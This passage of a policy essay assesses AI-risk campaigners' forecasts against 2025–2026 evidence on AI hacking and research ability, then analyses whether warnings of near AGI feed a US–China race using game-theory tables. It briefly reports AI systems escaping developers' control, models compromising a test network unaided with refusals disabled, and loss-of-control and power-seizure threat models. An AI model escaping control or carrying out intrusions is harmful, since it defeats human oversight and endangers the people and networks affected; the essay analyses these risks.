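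If that was a dangerous capability, it arrived at the very end of PauseAI's range. PauseAI had added that it might come sooner than a year or two, and it didn't. If "dangerous" meant that AI would escape its developers' control, the first widely reported cases came in the summer, a few months late. PauseAI never defined "dangerous", so it can't claim a clear success.

### The best hackers

PauseAI said that the world would enter "a new regime of increased risk" once AI could either hack better than the best hackers or do AI research as well as the best researchers. Neither threshold had a date, so the question is whether AI has crossed them by December 2026.

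In hacking, AI is close to the threshold and may have crossed it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, as a company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

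The models had some advantages that a real attacker would lack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that might make a public version refuse the job. No security team was watching the network, while a real company might notice the intruder. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a head start.

The institute also didn't give a leading human team the same network to break into, so its results don't show how the models compare with the best hackers. But a criminal who can buy an attack for $50, and another if it fails, doesn't need the best hacker, so AI could put the world in PauseAI's regime of increased risk without passing its test.

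### The best AI researchers

The evidence on AI research is more mixed. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

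The models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new ways of evaluating AI. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures matter more for PauseAI's threshold than the successes in coding, because a leading researcher is valuable largely for knowing which experiments are worth running.

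Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other kinds of work might not have sped up as much.

The chart has a flaw, but it mostly affects older results. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 without much improvement in the model, while the same tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours was far more difficult. The best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this flaw can't explain the growth since then.

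Results from real work are less impressive than METR's chart. OpenAI reported in November that its agents, working unaided, had completed about 46 per cent of the research tasks assigned to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent when writing the code that serves models to users. So OpenAI's agents complete about half of the tasks that take a person roughly three hours, while the best agent in METR's tests has the same success rate on tasks that take 27 hours.

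The gap grows when the work has to be reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 177 times as long as Google's. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

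Naam's critics answer that some of the tasks people give AI at work may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, even a perfect researcher could not reach the 80 per cent figure. The critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied.

Anthropic's progress is harder to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI probably caused most of the increase. But Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several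 plausible interpretations.

AI speeds up AI research considerably but has not been shown to do it as well as the best people. OpenAI's targets are consistent with this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company met its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If PauseAI had named a year in 2024 for AI to match the best human researchers, critics might now have a failed prediction to quote.

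### The slump of 2025

Critics declared the warnings discredited in 2025, without waiting for a predicted date to pass. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and many users thought it was only slightly better than the models they already had. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now effectively disproved. The period covered by *AI 2027*, the best-known dated scenario, would not end for more than two years.

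Many forecasters were also coming to expect AGI later. By November Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, put his median at about 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that over the year to February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus pushed their dates back by two years, to a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033. The Metaculus definition requires skill with robots, so slow progress in robotics could lengthen the forecast even if AI was getting better at office work.

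Critics could also cite a survey published in March 2025 by a large association of AI researchers, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. However, the question was about current methods, not when AGI would arrive, and someone who calls an outcome unlikely may still give it a 10 or 20 per cent chance.

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose comparison with aliens Colbourn had borrowed, replied in MIT Technology Review that December. He said the case for AI safety had never depended on AGI being imminent. If astronomers said that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2067, he pointed out, nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to think about it.

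This is a good defence of research, regulation and preparation, which would all take many years. It is a weaker defence of anyone who told the public to act because AGI might be months away. A call to pause immediately falls somewhere between the two.

The slump doesn't seem to have hurt the campaigns much. ControlAI's list of British lawmakers more than quadrupled between May 2025 and the end of January 2026, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* gathered its signatures within months of GPT-5's release. Neither text commits its signatories to a date, so a disappointing model didn't contradict what they had signed. Most lawmakers had probably also never heard of the argument over GPT-5. These campaigns show that undated warnings can gain support while forecasts are lengthening, but they don't show how a dated warning would have done.

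### The reversal of 2026

The judgement that AGI was not imminent began to look premature within months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

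The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours came from a different, harder set of tasks, so it can't show how good Cotra's guess was. But it is close to the 24 hours she first chose, and she may have decided too quickly that she was wrong.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* changed more dramatically. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 per cent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also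 gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind the 1.7 figure. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Naam, writing eleven days later, thought data from real work pointed the other way.

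Officials and company scientists had their own reasons for alarm. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was increasing the dangers and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. The warnings may have lost trust in 2025, but the surge of sign-ups that month showed that they had an enormous audience a year later.

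Events so far support the people who told the worried researcher in 2023 that visible progress would protect the campaigners, and weaken the premise that trust disappears when the warning matters most. Doubts about the campaigners grew when AI progress seemed to slow, and faded when it sped up. That pattern would help campaigners if it continued, but it has happened only once, and it depends on AI becoming visibly more capable before it becomes extremely dangerous. If MIRI is right to expect sudden jumps, one could come during the next slump, when trust in the campaigners may be low.

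The November forecast also gives critics a new date to wait for. A campaigner who drops the probabilities and repeats only the headline, that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all, risks much more credibility than PauseAI did with its 15 per cent. Suppose the campaigner's claim is taken to mean a 70 per cent chance, and a listener gives equal weight to that forecast and a sceptic's 10 per cent. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the weight the listener gives the campaigner's forecast should fall from 50 per cent to 25. Even then, the two sides may disagree about whether the forecast failed, because the test is whether AI companies would rather keep their researchers or their AI, and only the companies will know that.

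## Whether saying AGI is near feeds a race

The other main objection to campaigning on short timelines is that the forecast can do harm when people believe it. A minister who hears that AGI may be a few years away could try to stop companies from building it, or could decide that her own country has to build it first. Critics say such campaigning encourages the second response and feeds race framing, which presents AI development as a contest that one's own country or company must win.

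### What the case for racing assumes

The case for racing to AGI combines three claims that people often run together:

- AGI is near
- whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else
- a rival will build it if we don't

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a nation's security must depend on who holds the advantage, though few people who expect a decisive advantage would deny that. They use "decisive advantage" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 sense of an advantage big enough to let its holder dominate the world.

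The argument for racing depends on all three claims. If AGI is forty years away, a country has time to spend the next ten on safety research. If AGI spreads through the world's economies as electricity did, coming second would not be disastrous. And if a country has no rival, it can take as long as it likes.

Pause campaigners agree with people who want to race that AGI may be near and that superintelligence would be enormously powerful. But they say nobody knows how to control it, so the country that built it would be destroyed along with its rivals. They think a treaty could stop rivals from building it. The main disagreement is therefore over whether winning the race would give a country any power.

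Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the decisive advantage for another reason. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A long lead is also hard to keep, because foreign spies can steal a model, competitors can train their own models on its answers, and a frightened rival might sabotage or bomb the data centre. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could create a long lead anyway. But it would also make the AI harder to control, so the leading country might still not gain a decisive advantage.

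### A race as a two-player game

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race to build AGI or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the view of people who support racing, which is that whoever builds AGI controls it. They give each country 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2 points each when they could have had 3.

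The payoffs change if the AI might escape control. Let *d* be the chance that it does, and suppose both countries then get 0. Racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − *d*) points on average, and racing against a rival is worth 2 × (1 − *d*).

| | Winner keeps control | Even chance of losing control | Certain loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 0 each |
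| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 0 each |

If *d* is above 25 per cent, racing alone is worth less than 3 points, so a country would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. It would still race if its rival did, unless it was certain the AI would escape. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

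Restraint in a trust dilemma is stable if each country is confident enough that the other is also holding back, which is why inspections matter. With an even chance of losing control, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the chance of losing control is 90 per cent, it needs only about 7 per cent confidence. Katzke and Futerman use different numbers, and with their 10 points each for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone, a country needs to be just over 11 per cent confident. They conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

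These points are only illustrative, and they treat defeat and extinction as equally bad. If extinction scored −6 instead of 0, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a 10 per cent risk rather than 25. But officials may not consider extinction worse than defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, as some people in the Cold War preferred nuclear war to communist rule. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a government sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence will escape, but a 20 per cent chance that China will otherwise build one. It goes ahead because it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction.

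Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoffs of racing to account for its dangers and the difficulty of dominating anyone. They give a country 3 points for racing alone and each country 1 point if both race, and they say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers a country still has no reason to hold back, because it does equally well either way if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. Their case therefore also rests on two further arguments, that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

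The table also leaves out war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which people played governments and AI companies. Countries that had fallen behind frequently started a conflict when a rival was about to deploy extremely powerful AI, even when the rival had made it safe. Players in a game risk nothing by starting a war, so real governments would probably be more careful. But if the leading country is likely to be attacked just before it wins, racing is worth less than the table shows.

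The table doesn't include the date of AGI's arrival. A short timeline makes the decision urgent, but whether racing is worthwhile depends on the chance of losing control. If a campaigner convinces a minister that AGI is near but not that it is dangerous, the minister still faces the choice in the left-hand column and has less time to make it.

### How a warning could backfire

Critics of the campaigns have good reasons to expect that saying AGI is near will feed a race. Ministers can see AI improving, and company heads tell them it will soon be more powerful still. The danger is harder to believe and much less welcome. Ministers also know how to speed up an industry with money, electricity and lighter rules, but nobody can yet tell them how to control a superintelligence. Campaigners sometimes make the problem worse by comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons, as Alex Sobel did in the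 House of Commons, because several governments that learned about nuclear weapons decided to build their own.

The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argues in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that warnings about existential risk portray flawed systems as all-powerful and feed "the idea of an arms race" in which America must keep them from China. It says the people most vocal about these fears have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. But its main example is a statement by OpenAI about how much human-level AI could help or damage society. That example shows a company using danger to advertise its product, which is little evidence of the effect of a group that wants the product banned.

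Academics had warned about race rhetoric years earlier. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of talking about a race separately from those of having one. They thought both could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation instead. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a more recent collection of essays from Cambridge fear that talk of an arms race could make one happen.

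Saying AGI is near could feed a race through the trust dilemma, in which each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An American official who announces that the United States must win therefore gives China a reason to race, even if neither country wanted to. The American researcher Samm Sacks saw a small example in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House had just published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a meeting she attended said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

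Vice President JD Vance may be the clearest case of an official who knew the full warning and still worried about the race with China. He had read *AI 2027*, which describes both AGI arriving soon and a catastrophe. When an interviewer asked him in May 2025 whether the United States might have to pause, he didn't dismiss the danger. He said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans under the power of Chinese AI. Evidence that a treaty could work might do more to persuade officials like Vance than further evidence of danger.

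### Where officials got the idea

The race framing is older than the campaigns. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper is dated November 2017, five and a half years before PauseAI existed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also traces American fears to 2017, when China said it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

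Officials in the Biden administration acted on the belief that AGI was near. According to Transformer, after ChatGPT came out they came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to have it would dominate the rest. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting it first, mainly by denying it advanced chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing a rival as part of racing, along with speeding up one's own companies.

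Transformer attributes this thinking to AI company leaders, especially Dario Amodei, to former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and to RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research centres that advise on security. It doesn't mention PauseAI, ControlAI or the Center for AI Policy. The first sweeping chip controls came out in October 2022, before any of these three groups started campaigning.

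Some of the ideas did come from people worried about AI safety. One of the people behind the chip controls had researched existential risk at Oxford, and a foundation concerned with global catastrophes funded both research centres. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting the hardware it runs on. PauseAI UK proposes to enforce a pause the same way, by restricting everyone's chips, but a government can apply the method only to a rival.

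The clearest official call for speed came in November 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission's report contained very little analysis of whether China was trying to build AGI, according to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

Companies still cite the nearness of AGI as a reason to stay ahead of China. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says AI equal to a "country of geniuses" may be close, and that this makes it more urgent to stop Chinese developers from getting around export controls and copying American models. The Wire China describes company heads who predict AGI within a few years, warn of disaster if China gets there first, and use the same argument to ask for more energy infrastructure.

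President Trump's administration has raced China on AI without agreeing that AGI is near. Of its advisers, Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea, and David Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology rather than Chinese. Industry lobbyists also appeal to competition with China. Lawfare quotes advertisements against state AI laws that warned, "we can't let China get the upper hand". These officials and lobbyists could have made the same arguments if nobody had ever forecast AGI.

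In September 2026, while Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction was still in the news, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He had been promising American dominance in AI since 2025, so the warning seems neither to have spurred him on nor to have slowed him. Senators from both parties responded to the same warning by negotiating a safety bill.

Campaigners probably did little to start the American race, because company heads had better access to officials and made bolder forecasts. The objection that saying AGI is near feeds a race may apply better in countries that have not yet decided whether to race. In Britain, Luciana Berger wants both recognition of the threat and investment in British AI, but a government could easily invest and ignore the threat.

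### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and found nothing in China's public statements or the available evidence on its investment to suggest that it was racing to AGI. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

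China specialists mostly agree that AGI isn't Beijing's main aim. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use rather than achieve AGI. China's main AI plan, which Transformer examined, focuses on spreading AI through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious national AGI project would require.

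An August report from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) said AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, though it was still not the guiding aim. Rendall and colleagues had cited the lack of technology controls as a sign that there was no real arms race, but in October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public and allows simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it is much looser than the secrecy around nuclear weapons.

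Several heads of Chinese AI companies also say they want to build AGI. A company could do so without the government having planned a race, so the evidence about Beijing's intentions doesn't fully answer the fear that China will build AGI if America stops. That evidence does suggest that China might accept limits more readily than supporters of racing assume. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the language of a race is changing how both countries understand their relationship, and risks making it worse.

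### The groups' answers about China

When García Martínez of ControlAI published her first account of briefing British lawmakers, a reader asked why she hadn't mentioned China and suggested that lawmakers might pay more attention to a familiar threat. She replied that China does come up in her meetings, and that her answer is that it is neither desirable nor inevitable to race to develop a technology that nobody understands and that is inherently risky, even without misuse. She didn't take up the suggestion to use China to get attention. Doing so would have risked making the mistake the critics describe.

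She disputes that anyone could win, but a lawmaker still wouldn't know from her answer what China will do. That uncertainty matters less to British lawmakers than to American ones. Britain's most important AI developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so a British ban would give up less national advantage than an American one.

Katzke and Futerman offer a fuller version of ControlAI's argument. They argue that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as deadly to its makers if they lost control of it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities jumped very suddenly, because otherwise rivals would keep up. But a sudden jump would also leave the least time to learn how to control it, so anyone who wants to race because the advantage would be so great can't easily dismiss the danger. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the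 AI could use it to seize power at home, which might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published a report on open-source AI and competition with China, and research on the flaws in framing AI development as a US-China race. It needed an answer about China more than the other groups did, because its model bill would have bound only American developers. If a safety audit delayed each new American AI model by a month, China would have a month to catch up. But CAIP weakened its case by recommending *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China race to superintelligence, because an aide who read the scenario quickly could have come away wanting the United States to win the race.

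PauseAI treats the race as a coordination problem in which everyone would be safer if all stopped, but nobody wants to stop alone. So it asks for an international treaty, which China would also have to sign. Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause is what one would expect from someone in a trust dilemma, but such support is easy to offer when there is no treaty to sign.

In reality there are more than two players, which makes the problem harder. If ten developers were each 95 per cent likely to keep an agreement, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would keep it would be only about 60 per cent. A treaty would have to make governments responsible for their own companies.

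Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden work from permitted work. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would be separate from the AI that businesses and armies use every day and would need enormous data centres visible by satellite. They admit a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, because AI's civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. Their argument favours ControlAI's narrower demand over PauseAI's.

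But the separation works best while superintelligence is far off. By late 2026, companies were using their commercial models to help build the next ones, so an inspector who found a giant data centre would still have to work out what it was being used for. If campaigners are right that AGI is near, a treaty is more urgent, but compliance is also harder to check.

### The evidence of late 2026

The United States has far more computing power than China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published on 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's biggest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. CAIP once said that the computing power used in training was growing 4.2-fold a year. If the Chinese site grew at that rate, it would take nearly two years to reach Colossus 2's present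 size, and it may well take longer because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

This helps the campaigners because it suggests that the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* did much to popularise the race, similarly argued in 2024 that America should build up a lead partly so that it could use some of it to work on safety. But a lead in data centres isn't the same as a lead in AI. Wilkins reports in Futurism that American private investors put $258.9 billion into AI in a year when Chinese ones put in $12.4 billion, yet Stanford researchers found that China appeared to have nearly erased any American lead.

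Such a small lead makes it riskier for America to pause alone, since even a short pause might use it up. It also makes a decisive advantage look less likely, because America had almost no lead despite nearly 21 times as much private investment as China. That comparison leaves out Chinese government spending, which may explain part of the result. But if AI takes over AI research, the country with more computing power can run more artificial researchers, so a gap in computing power that has mattered little so far could suddenly matter a great deal.

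The American government doesn't always behave as though it were in a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. An administration that thought AGI would arrive soon and decide who ruled the world would hardly let its rival buy the means to build it. In the spring of 2026, the American and Chinese governments were also considering official talks about AI.

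International agreements have made less progress. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

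PauseAI could fairly say that the Paris Call doesn't test its theory, because nobody has offered the United States and China a treaty with inspections and been refused. Their absence from the Call is still discouraging, because countries usually build trust by keeping small promises before they make large ones, and the two that matter most declined a very small one. The United States may be harder to persuade than China, given Trump's hostility to global control of AI, though China's position is less clear.

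Two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He can't make any country take part. His deadline falls in November 2027, and Lifland and colleagues expect that AI better than the best human researchers will probably exist by the end of that year unless companies slow down. If they are right, governments that met the deadline would have only weeks to put the framework into effect.
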